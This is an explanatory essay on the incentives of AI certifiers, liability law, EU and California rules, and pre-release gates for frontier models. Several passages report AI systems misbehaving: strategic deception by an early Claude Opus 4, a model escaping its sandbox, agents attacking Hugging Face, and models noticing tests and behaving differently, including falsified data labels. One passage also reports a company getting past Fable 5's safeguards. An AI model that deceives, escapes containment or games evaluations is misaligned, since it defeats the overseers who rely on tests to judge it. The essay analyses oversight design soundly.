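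In 2012 college accreditors cited weak finances in 62% of terminations and 58% of probations. Barmak Nassirian, a critic of the accreditors quoted by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, said they had taken "the accounting path out" because they were unsure how to judge academic quality, and so penalised colleges too poor to fight back. The accreditors might reply that a college about to go bankrupt endangers its students, and that graduation rates are a crude measure of teaching. But an AI certifier will also be tempted to penalise the failures that are easiest to prove, since it is much easier to show that a developer has lost its training records than that its model would help someone build a weapon.

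Regional accreditors reviewed colleges whose graduation rates were about half the national average or lower. According to the Center for American Progress, the review led to no immediate sanctions.

Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, the rate at which a certifier withdraws certificates will be almost useless for judging how strict it is. Suppose a certifier has six clients, each with a 5% chance per year of deserving to lose its certificate. Even if the certifier were perfectly strict, it would have about a one in five chance of withdrawing no certificates in five years (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Outsiders will learn more from the faults the certifier recorded and what each client did about them.

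### The certifier's incentives

Leniency saves the certifier a client's fee but puts its reputation at risk if someone finds out.

Suppose a hypothetical certifier has 20 equal clients and its business is worth $10 million, or $500,000 per client. It discovers that one client is hiding a serious failure. If it withdraws the certificate, it loses that client and keeps a business worth $9.5 million. If it stays quiet, it keeps the full $10 million unless the failure becomes public, in which case it loses everything. With a 3% chance of exposure, staying quiet has an expected value of 0.97 × $10 million = $9.7 million, which is more than the certifier would keep by withdrawing the certificate. At 6%, the expected value falls to $9.4 million, so withdrawing is better.

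In this example, withdrawing a certificate is profitable only if the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of the certifier's business. That threshold is 5% with 20 equal clients but 25% with four, which is a problem for anyone who wants to specialise in certifying frontier developers. If a scandal would destroy only half the business, the thresholds double to 10% and 50%. Strictness can also attract clients who want a respected certificate, or drive away those who fear losing theirs.

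Roland Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, analysed a market in which a producer can bribe the certifier to pass a bad product. A certifier that takes the bribe loses its credibility and therefore its future profits, so it stays honest only if those profits are worth more than the bribe. Strausz showed that this can require fees higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. A larger certifier also has more future business to lose, which makes it easier to keep honest, so the market tends towards a single firm.

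In AI, the bribe would more likely be a consulting contract than cash. Strausz's result suggests that encouraging many certifiers to compete on price could make them less honest. But if a monopoly certifier were incompetent, developers would have nowhere else to go. Strausz's model also assumes that buyers find out how good the product was. Buyers of a frontier AI model may not, because its worst failures could be rare or happen out of sight.

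*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, examines whether reputation could keep credit rating agencies honest. These agencies had given excellent ratings to many of the complex mortgage investments that collapsed in the financial crisis. In the paper's model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always exploits that reputation by inflating ratings.

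On this view, an accounting firm that does some AI certification has less reason to be lenient than a start-up that does nothing else. But if the firm's other income comes from the same client, it adds to the pressure to be lenient. Having many clients doesn't guarantee strictness either, since Arthur Andersen had thousands besides Enron. The paper proposes that companies pay a central platform, which would choose and pay the rating agency. This is similar to the central fund and assigned auditors in Gujarat.

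In June, the American hospital regulator CMS (2026) announced a rule that targets accreditors' consulting income. It bars them from running mock inspections for hospitals they accredit, either before a first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal, and requires inspections to be unannounced. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission's approval period cut short by CMS over survey concerns* reports that in 2020 CMS renewed the commission's approval for only two years instead of the maximum six. Such pressure helps because it gives the certifier something to lose before there is a scandal.

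### Two lax certifiers

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal and found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. Edelman also reported that TRUSTe had received more than 3,000 complaints over several years and had not revoked a seal in response to any of them.

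In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had said that it rechecked every client each year, but between 2006 and 2013 it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times. It had also let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to stop misrepresenting its procedures and to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. The FTC's case concerned false statements about the checks, so a certifier that promised less might have avoided such a case.

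The breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did far more harm. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. PIP could sell them across the European Union because the German company TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Until then, TÜV Rheinland had no finding on which to base a withdrawal, however willing it might have been to punish PIP.

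Patients sued TÜV Rheinland in several countries. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The certifier did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. A German patient lost her case later that year, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

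The ruling gave certifiers an incentive to look less closely, since they would then have less evidence to act on. EU lawmakers partly fixed this for medical devices by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years. An AI certifier's contract should give it the right to conduct unannounced audits too. Just as PIP hid silicone from its auditors, a developer could show auditors a model with strong safeguards and give customers a different one.

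### What AI certificates are worth

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's procedures, so the certifier would have grounds to suspend it after a model failed a test only if the failure showed that the company had ignored those procedures. AIUC-1 is closer to product certification because it includes technical tests of the AI agent itself.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have lost either certificate for cause. The standards are new and few frontier developers hold certificates, so this is weak evidence about their certifiers. Also, unless a register gives the reason for a company's removal, outsiders can't tell whether the company failed an audit, changed certifiers or decided not to renew.

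In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) suspended the certification of IOI, a Malaysian producer, over complaints about its plantations in Indonesia. Unilever, Mars and Kellogg's all moved to stop buying from IOI. IOI sued the RSPO, dropped the suit within weeks, and regained its certification in August after producing a plan to fix the problems. The sanction worked because large customers had promised to buy certified oil and could get it from other suppliers.

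It is less clear who would react in AI. Large companies and governments increasingly ask suppliers for certificates, so a developer could lose some contracts if its certificate were suspended. Suppose a developer sells $500 million a year to customers that want an ISO 42001 certificate, and a six-month suspension drives away a tenth of those sales while it lasts. The developer would lose $500 million × 0.5 × 0.1 = $25 million. In the earlier deterrence example, finishing the safeguards cost $40 million, so even the certainty of suspension would not have persuaded the developer to finish them. These numbers are invented, but the developer could estimate the real ones quite easily.

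AIUC-1 may have more force, because the company behind it also arranges insurance for AI agents. If the insurance depended on the certificate, withdrawal would leave the holder to pay for its agents' mistakes. The insurer would also have a reason to want a strict certifier. But an AI agent can keep working without a certificate, whereas a ship that loses its class certificate may be unable to sail.

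### SB 813 and the lost liability shield

California came close to creating a much more powerful AI certificate with a bill called SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against a lawsuit, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

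Under the bill, the certifier would have had to decertify any model that failed its requirements. The defence applied only if the model was certified when the injury happened, so a developer that lost its certificate would have faced lawsuits over any later harm. For a model with millions of users, those lawsuits could have cost far more than losing a few contracts, so the bill would have greatly raised L in the deterrence condition.

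The attorney general could also have revoked a certifier's designation if it had submitted a misleading plan, systematically failed to follow its plan, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. The same applied if a model it had certified caused significant harm. This would have given certifiers a strong reason to withdraw a doubtful certificate before anything went wrong.

The committee's analysis still criticised the bill, arguing that immunity from lawsuits makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear their losses. The certifiers would also have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify. Developers would have paid a great deal for immunity, and this would have worsened the bribery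 problem in Strausz's model.

A May 2025 version of the bill weakened the shield by replacing the full defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The bill stalled in committee that month. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption or the duty to decertify. A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

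The commission was also supposed to write two levels of standard by July 2026, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes business groups that called the existing AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" when discussing a companion bill, AB 1405. They wanted rules for auditors' conduct before anyone relied on their work. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI. In August legislators dropped the commission and gave a smaller task to the existing Government Operations Agency. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 9 September.

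The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, provides for sanctions against IVOs but not against models. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation that take account of poor standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. IVOs may charge market rates but may not let payment depend on the result. They have no power under the law to restrict, recall or decertify a model, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

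An IVO could still issue a certificate under a private contract and withdraw it later, but the law attaches no penalty to the withdrawal. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so having had one helps the developer a little. The text does not specify what happens if the auditor later withdraws its approval.

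AB 1405, signed at the same time, regulates a wider group of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a major role in the audited matter in the previous 12 months. In each report, they must list the deficiencies, suggest repairs where appropriate, and state what they could not examine.

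The auditor gives this report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a developer could keep a very bad report private. If the auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register, after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

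Together the two laws should make leniency riskier for auditors. An auditor removed from the register would lose all its business from these audits in California, and anyone can report misconduct, including the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. In the example with 20 clients, this makes a lenient certifier more likely to be penalized. But the laws do almost nothing to make failure more damaging for the developer, which was the purpose of the original certificate.

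### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives private certifiers the power to suspend or withdraw a certificate, which California's laws do not. EU governments designate organisations called notified bodies, many of them private companies, to assess products before sale. If a notified body finds that a high-risk AI system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 44 requires it to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond proportionately and give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. The body must also report the withdrawal to the public authority that supervises it.

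Where the Act requires such a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market without it, so losing one can do far more harm than driving away customers who care about certification. Certificates last up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and up to four years for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. If a notified body loses its designation, its certificates can stay valid for nine months in some circumstances while another body takes over. California's SB 813 has no such provision for the clients of a suspended IVO.

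These certificates will cover few of the systems that most worry frontier evaluators. Providers can assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, which need a notified body's assessment only if the provider has not fully applied the official standards. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT do not need a notified body's certificate, because the Act puts them under the European Commission's supervision.

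In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements that the certificates attest to, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

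## Stopping a release before dangerous capabilities reach users

Neither California nor the EU requires a frontier model to have a private certificate, so a developer that loses one can still release the model. A pre-deployment gate goes further by forbidding the developer to release a model, or use it internally, until the model meets stated conditions. The leading developers have written such gates into their own safety frameworks.

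### Who can say no

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. Google DeepMind's version is the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | What should hold a model back | Who decides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
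| Anthropic | A judgement that the benefits don't justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on rivals posing similar risks | Review risk reports and publish comments |
| OpenAI | A "High" capability without sufficient safeguards stops release; a "Critical" one requires safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Run tests that supplement OpenAI's own |
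| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case | Internal governance bodies | Test or advise when Google invites them |

No outside evaluator can veto a release at any of the three companies. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each model, and gives reviewers 30 days to comment. It must obtain a full outside review if the report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits important information from its public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the choice of reviewers, can also request a review of all or part of a report, though that review may stay private. Anthropic can release a model to customers before either kind of review is finished.

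OpenAI has the closest thing to an outside veto. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its non-profit's Safety and Security Committee would keep the power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that early signs suggest the non-profit is exercising too little oversight.

All three developers have made their promises depend partly on their rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable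 model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update to the policy so far. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as its version history points out, and the new policy may be more honest than a promise the company would have broken under pressure. But an evaluator who finds a safeguard missing can no longer tell Anthropic that it promised not to release the model, and can only dispute the company's weighing of risks and benefits.

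OpenAI added a similar escape clause in April 2025 that lets it "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent bodies could enforce high standards by voluntary agreement in the meantime. A developer could agree by contract not to release a model until a named evaluator approves it. The evaluator would lose little money if the developer broke the agreement, so the contract would need to set the damages in advance. American courts won't enforce a sum that looks like a punishment,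 so it would have to be a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure.

In a partial precedent, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had done so. Microsoft had the bargaining power to insist on this, but no evaluator has anything close to that power.

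### The stops so far

| Episode | Who raised the alarm | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Another company | US Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew both on 12 June and restored them on 1 July |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
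| OpenAI training and evaluation, September 2026 | OpenAI, after a research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Six-week delay, which may grow |

There is no public record of a private overseer imposing a halt on a frontier developer. Apollo Research came closest when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's log of its tests, records that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Anthropic published the advice, blamed much of the behaviour on a training fault that it said it had largely fixed, and released a different version. Anthropic had always meant to keep training the model, so the episode doesn't show what it would have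 done if Apollo had objected to the finished version.

In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Refusing to endorse a model is among the few sanctions an evaluator controls completely, but it did not delay Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6.

The Commerce Department's order was much more forceful. It effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*. The order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests, rather than after a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response, which makes it hard to tell whether the government was judging the model or the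 company.

OpenAI's pauses set back its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding the company's test environments. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, on the latest models it intended to deploy. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, but OpenAI decided what to stop and for how long.

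The developer also decided when to start again. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after it got around its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), then restored access weeks later. The post reports that a search of the literature for clear conditions for resuming found only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", apart from standards for protecting model weights. An overseer that helps to negotiate a pause should get the conditions for ending it in writing on the first day, because otherwise the developer can decide for itself that it has met them.

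Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which leaves room for narrower access. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is thin evidence, but it suggests that these investors did not accept developers' usual argument that delay is ruinous.

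The federal government has so far encouraged this kind of self-restraint instead of replacing it. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves".

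### How a private surveyor keeps a ship in port

A private body with no legal power to forbid an activity can still stop it if it controls something the other party needs. Shipping has worked this way for more than two centuries. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, DNV and Bureau Veritas write technical rules for hulls and machinery and inspect ships against them. A ship that meets the rules is "in class".

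Surveyors visit every year and do a much fuller survey every five years. If a surveyor finds badly corroded plating, the society imposes a condition of class, which requires the owner to repair it by a deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the society can suspend the ship's class, and it normally withdraws class if the problem lasts another six months.

A ship classification society can't physically stop a ship from sailing, but insurers, lenders, charterers and governments base their own decisions on whether the ship is "in class", meaning that the society certifies it meets its rules. Standard London terms for hull insurance end the cover automatically when a ship loses class, or at its next port if it is at sea. The mutual insurers that cover oil spills and injuries also require class, as do most ship mortgages and charter contracts. An international treaty, SOLAS, requires ships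 to meet the structural rules of a recognised society or equivalent national standards. Many governments let the same societies issue their official safety certificates, and port inspectors can detain a ship whose certificates aren't valid. An owner who ignores corroded plating may therefore lose insurance, finance, customers and access to ports because of a decision by a private surveyor whom the owner pays.

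Shipowners used to avoid repairs required by their classification society by moving to a more lenient one, a practice known as class hopping. The main societies, whose association covers more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, now follow a common transfer procedure. The new society must get the ship's record from the old one and make the owner carry out overdue repairs. AI evaluators do not yet have a similar procedure for developers who switch evaluators.

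The system sometimes fails. The tanker *Erika* was in class when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later convicted the Italian society that had passed it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the leading Western societies withdrew their services from Russian ships, and the Indian Register of Shipping took on dozens of tankers managed by a Dubai affiliate of Russia's state shipping company. Many other tankers now carry sanctioned oil with papers from obscure societies and insurance that may never pay out, because some ports and buyers accept them. Loss of class is a powerful sanction only where insurers and ports require certification from a society they trust.

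### Insurers, cloud providers, customers and app stores

AI has possible counterparts to each of these, but none yet depends on an evaluator's finding the way hull insurance depends on a ship's class.

The comparison with shipping is weakest for insurers, because a shipowner can hardly trade without cover and a frontier developer can. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is small compared with the claims it might face, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. If an insurer cancelled such a policy, the developer would bear more of any losses, but the model would stay online. Insurers have more influence over customers such as hospitals and banks, which may refuse to run an agent that their own insurers won't cover.

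Cloud providers could obstruct a release by withholding computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs, and a model can't serve millions of users without it. There is a precedent for cutting off a customer in this way. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. A frontier developer would struggle to move that quickly because it needs huge numbers of specialised chips.

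But the providers have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so no outside host could cut off Gemini. A provider that cut off a developer would also lose a contract worth billions. In June 2026 the government took the decisive step, though a cloud provider was closely involved. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Sexton cites, the Fable 5 order resulted from talks between Amazon's chief executive and American officials.

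Large customers can refuse to move to a new model until an adverse finding is resolved. The developer loses sales, and refusing is easy for customers because they can keep using the old model. But this doesn't stop other people from misusing the new one. App stores can remove a phone app within hours, as Apple and Google did with Parler's, but users would still have the website, and businesses connect to models through APIs, which app stores don't control. Google also competes with the developers whose apps it would remove.

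The most promising way to copy ship classification is a clause in cloud contracts. It could require the provider to stop serving one named model 48 hours after a recognised evaluator reports a severe, unrepaired failure, and to resume once the evaluator reports a successful retest. The developer's older models would stay online, so thousands of businesses would keep their service and the provider would be more likely to comply. The clause would have to be automatic, because a provider that could choose whether to act would face commercial pressure not to.

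Anthropic or OpenAI would have little reason to accept such a clause from one provider if another offered the same chips without it. Insurers or a large government customer could push for it. The providers could also agree among themselves to require it, but that would raise antitrust concerns.

### How sure must the overseer be?

Most models that fail a test may be safe, even if the test is fairly good. Suppose 5% of new frontier models have a dangerous ability that their safeguards don't contain, and a test fails 90% of these models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those fail. Of the 950 safe models, 95 also fail. A model that fails has about a 32% chance (45 of 140) of being dangerous.

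Whether 32% is high enough to justify holding the model depends on how much harm a dangerous release would cause. In the earlier example, a month's work on safeguards cost $40 million. If a month is long enough to remove the danger, holding the model is worthwhile when 0.32 × the expected harm from a dangerous release is more than $40 million, which means harm above about $125 million. A wave of attacks on hospitals could easily exceed that. If the failure would cost only $20 million to clean up, the overseer should let the release go ahead and insist on a repair.

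The same calculation shows that a pass proves little about a model's safety. Five of the 860 models that pass, or about 0.6%, are dangerous. If a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm, the expected loss from releasing a model that has passed is still about $58 million. Another month of work would be worth its cost if it reliably found and removed the danger. For the gravest risks, an overseer needs a much better test than this one before it can clear any model for release.

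A second test is often the cheapest way to check a doubtful first result. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both has an 81% chance of being dangerous. If the model passes the second test, the chance returns to 5%. But evaluators who use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice a second result would change the probability less.

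The developer may also expect to pay for only part of the harm a model causes. If it expects to pay a tenth, through lawsuits and lost business, it will hold a failed model back only if the total harm would exceed about $1.25 billion. This gap between the developer's losses and the total harm is the main economic reason to give an outsider some say over release. But an overseer will probably want to hold back too many models, because it pays none of the cost of delay and gets the blame if it clears one that does damage.

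These calculations assume that a dangerous model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 5% to 3.4%. If the test caught only 10%, the same rate at which it fails safe models, the result would carry no information.

Apollo has repeatedly found that models suspect they are being tested, which makes their results hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it also remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time for testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when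 asked whether it was being evaluated.

An overseer can respond by making tests more realistic or by examining records of how the model behaved during ordinary work inside the company. It can also require the developer to show why a clean result is believable. That requirement is reasonable before a release that could be catastrophic, but as a general rule it would let an overseer block almost any model, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model isn't changing its behavior for the test.

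### Why timing decides so much

Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. OpenAI had known since 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. Apollo's assessment is dated 3 September in its log. An evaluator given three days at the end of such a process can find an obvious fault but has little chance of changing the plan.

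A legal deadline can also let a model reach users before its evaluation is finished. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises a proposal that would require CAISI, the American government's evaluator, to test each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute says the requirement would constrain developers only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". Without a deadline, however, a slow or understaffed evaluator could stop a release by not finishing its tests. A fairer rule would follow the strong time clause in a testing contract, with one extension if the evaluator finds something serious.

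A gate at public release can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but staff could have been using the model for weeks by then. Developers need gates before large-scale training and before wide use by staff. OpenAI has moved in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, which argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

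An AI company can halt its own work very quickly. Since August, OpenAI has expected its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No outside body could match that speed, but it could check the logs afterwards and publish how often staff ignored or overruled an alert. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff may be close enough to the work to do this.

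Timing matters most for open weights, because no one can withdraw them once the developer has published them. The June order could take Fable 5 offline because Anthropic ran the model on servers it could control. An overseer should treat publishing the weights as a separate decision with a stricter standard. One sensible sequence is to offer the model as a hosted service, spend several months studying how people attack it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

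### Joint refusals and antitrust law

A cloud clause or a promise not to release would work best if all the big companies adopted it together. In the United States, agreeing to do so could violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone who loses business because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

The Supreme Court case closest to a private overseer blocking an AI model's release is *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and awarded a seal of approval. Radiant said that the association had refused its burner a seal on arbitrary grounds, that rival manufacturers had influenced the tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Court held that this, if true, was an illegal boycott. If suppliers refused to provide computing power for a model that failed a private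 evaluation, they and the overseer might face a similar claim.

A safety motive does not by itself protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A pact among AI developers to slow down because racing is unsafe would face a similar objection. A narrower agreement, under which each developer must fix a defined flaw before release, has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge because it leaves developers free to compete on everything else.

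Courts have imposed liability when interested companies captured a standard-setting process. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code. The Supreme Court allowed a large award against the company. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to a competitor used an engineering society's name to cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's boiler device. The Court held the society liable even though its leaders had not approved the scheme. An AI overseer should take *Hydrolevel* seriously because many of its experts will have worked for the companies it judges.

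Joint refusals to deal are not always illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a buying cooperative to defend its expulsion of a member because no one had shown that the cooperative controlled something its competitors needed. The more AI developers need the chips or cloud services behind a gate, the better the gate works, but the greater the legal risk. The overseer can lower that risk by publishing objective criteria, keeping competitors out of individual decisions, and offering an appeal. Separate contracts between the overseer and each developer are also safer than a contract among the developers, although a court could still find an illegal agreement if the overseer passed promises between them.

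In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs will need to prove an actual agreement. Executives publicly taking the same position isn't enough, even if each hopes the others will follow. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety staff at different companies from talking to one another.

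Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The argument for a waiver is that a developer may hold back a dangerous model only if it knows its rivals will too, and it can't find that out without talking to them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for this kind of coordination, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.

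The argument against an antitrust exemption is that companies could use safety meetings to delay products, divide customers or write tests that only they can pass. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A 2004 statute already lets bodies that develop standards limit their liability to ordinary damages if they notify the government, though it doesn't protect the companies taking part. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A written answer covering one specific condition for release would probably provide most of the benefits of an exemption with much less room for abuse.

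### The case for a binding gate

In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards. A qualified third party would test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813 lists these as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

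Such a law would solve the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its own promise, because it would apply to its rivals too. It would also force developers to consider harm to people who never bought their products, and it would be more predictable than the June order. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, points out that the White House can already block models at will, without a settled test or a duty to explain its decisions.

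The aviation comparison also has a weakness, because AI evaluators have no test for deception comparable to loading a wing until it breaks, from which engineers can learn a good deal about the next wing of the same design. If Apollo's tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way, a law that made release depend on similar tests might clear dangerous models and delay safe ones. Delay would also do harm, since some of the people waiting for a strong cyber model would use it to repair their systems. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, which would reduce that harm.

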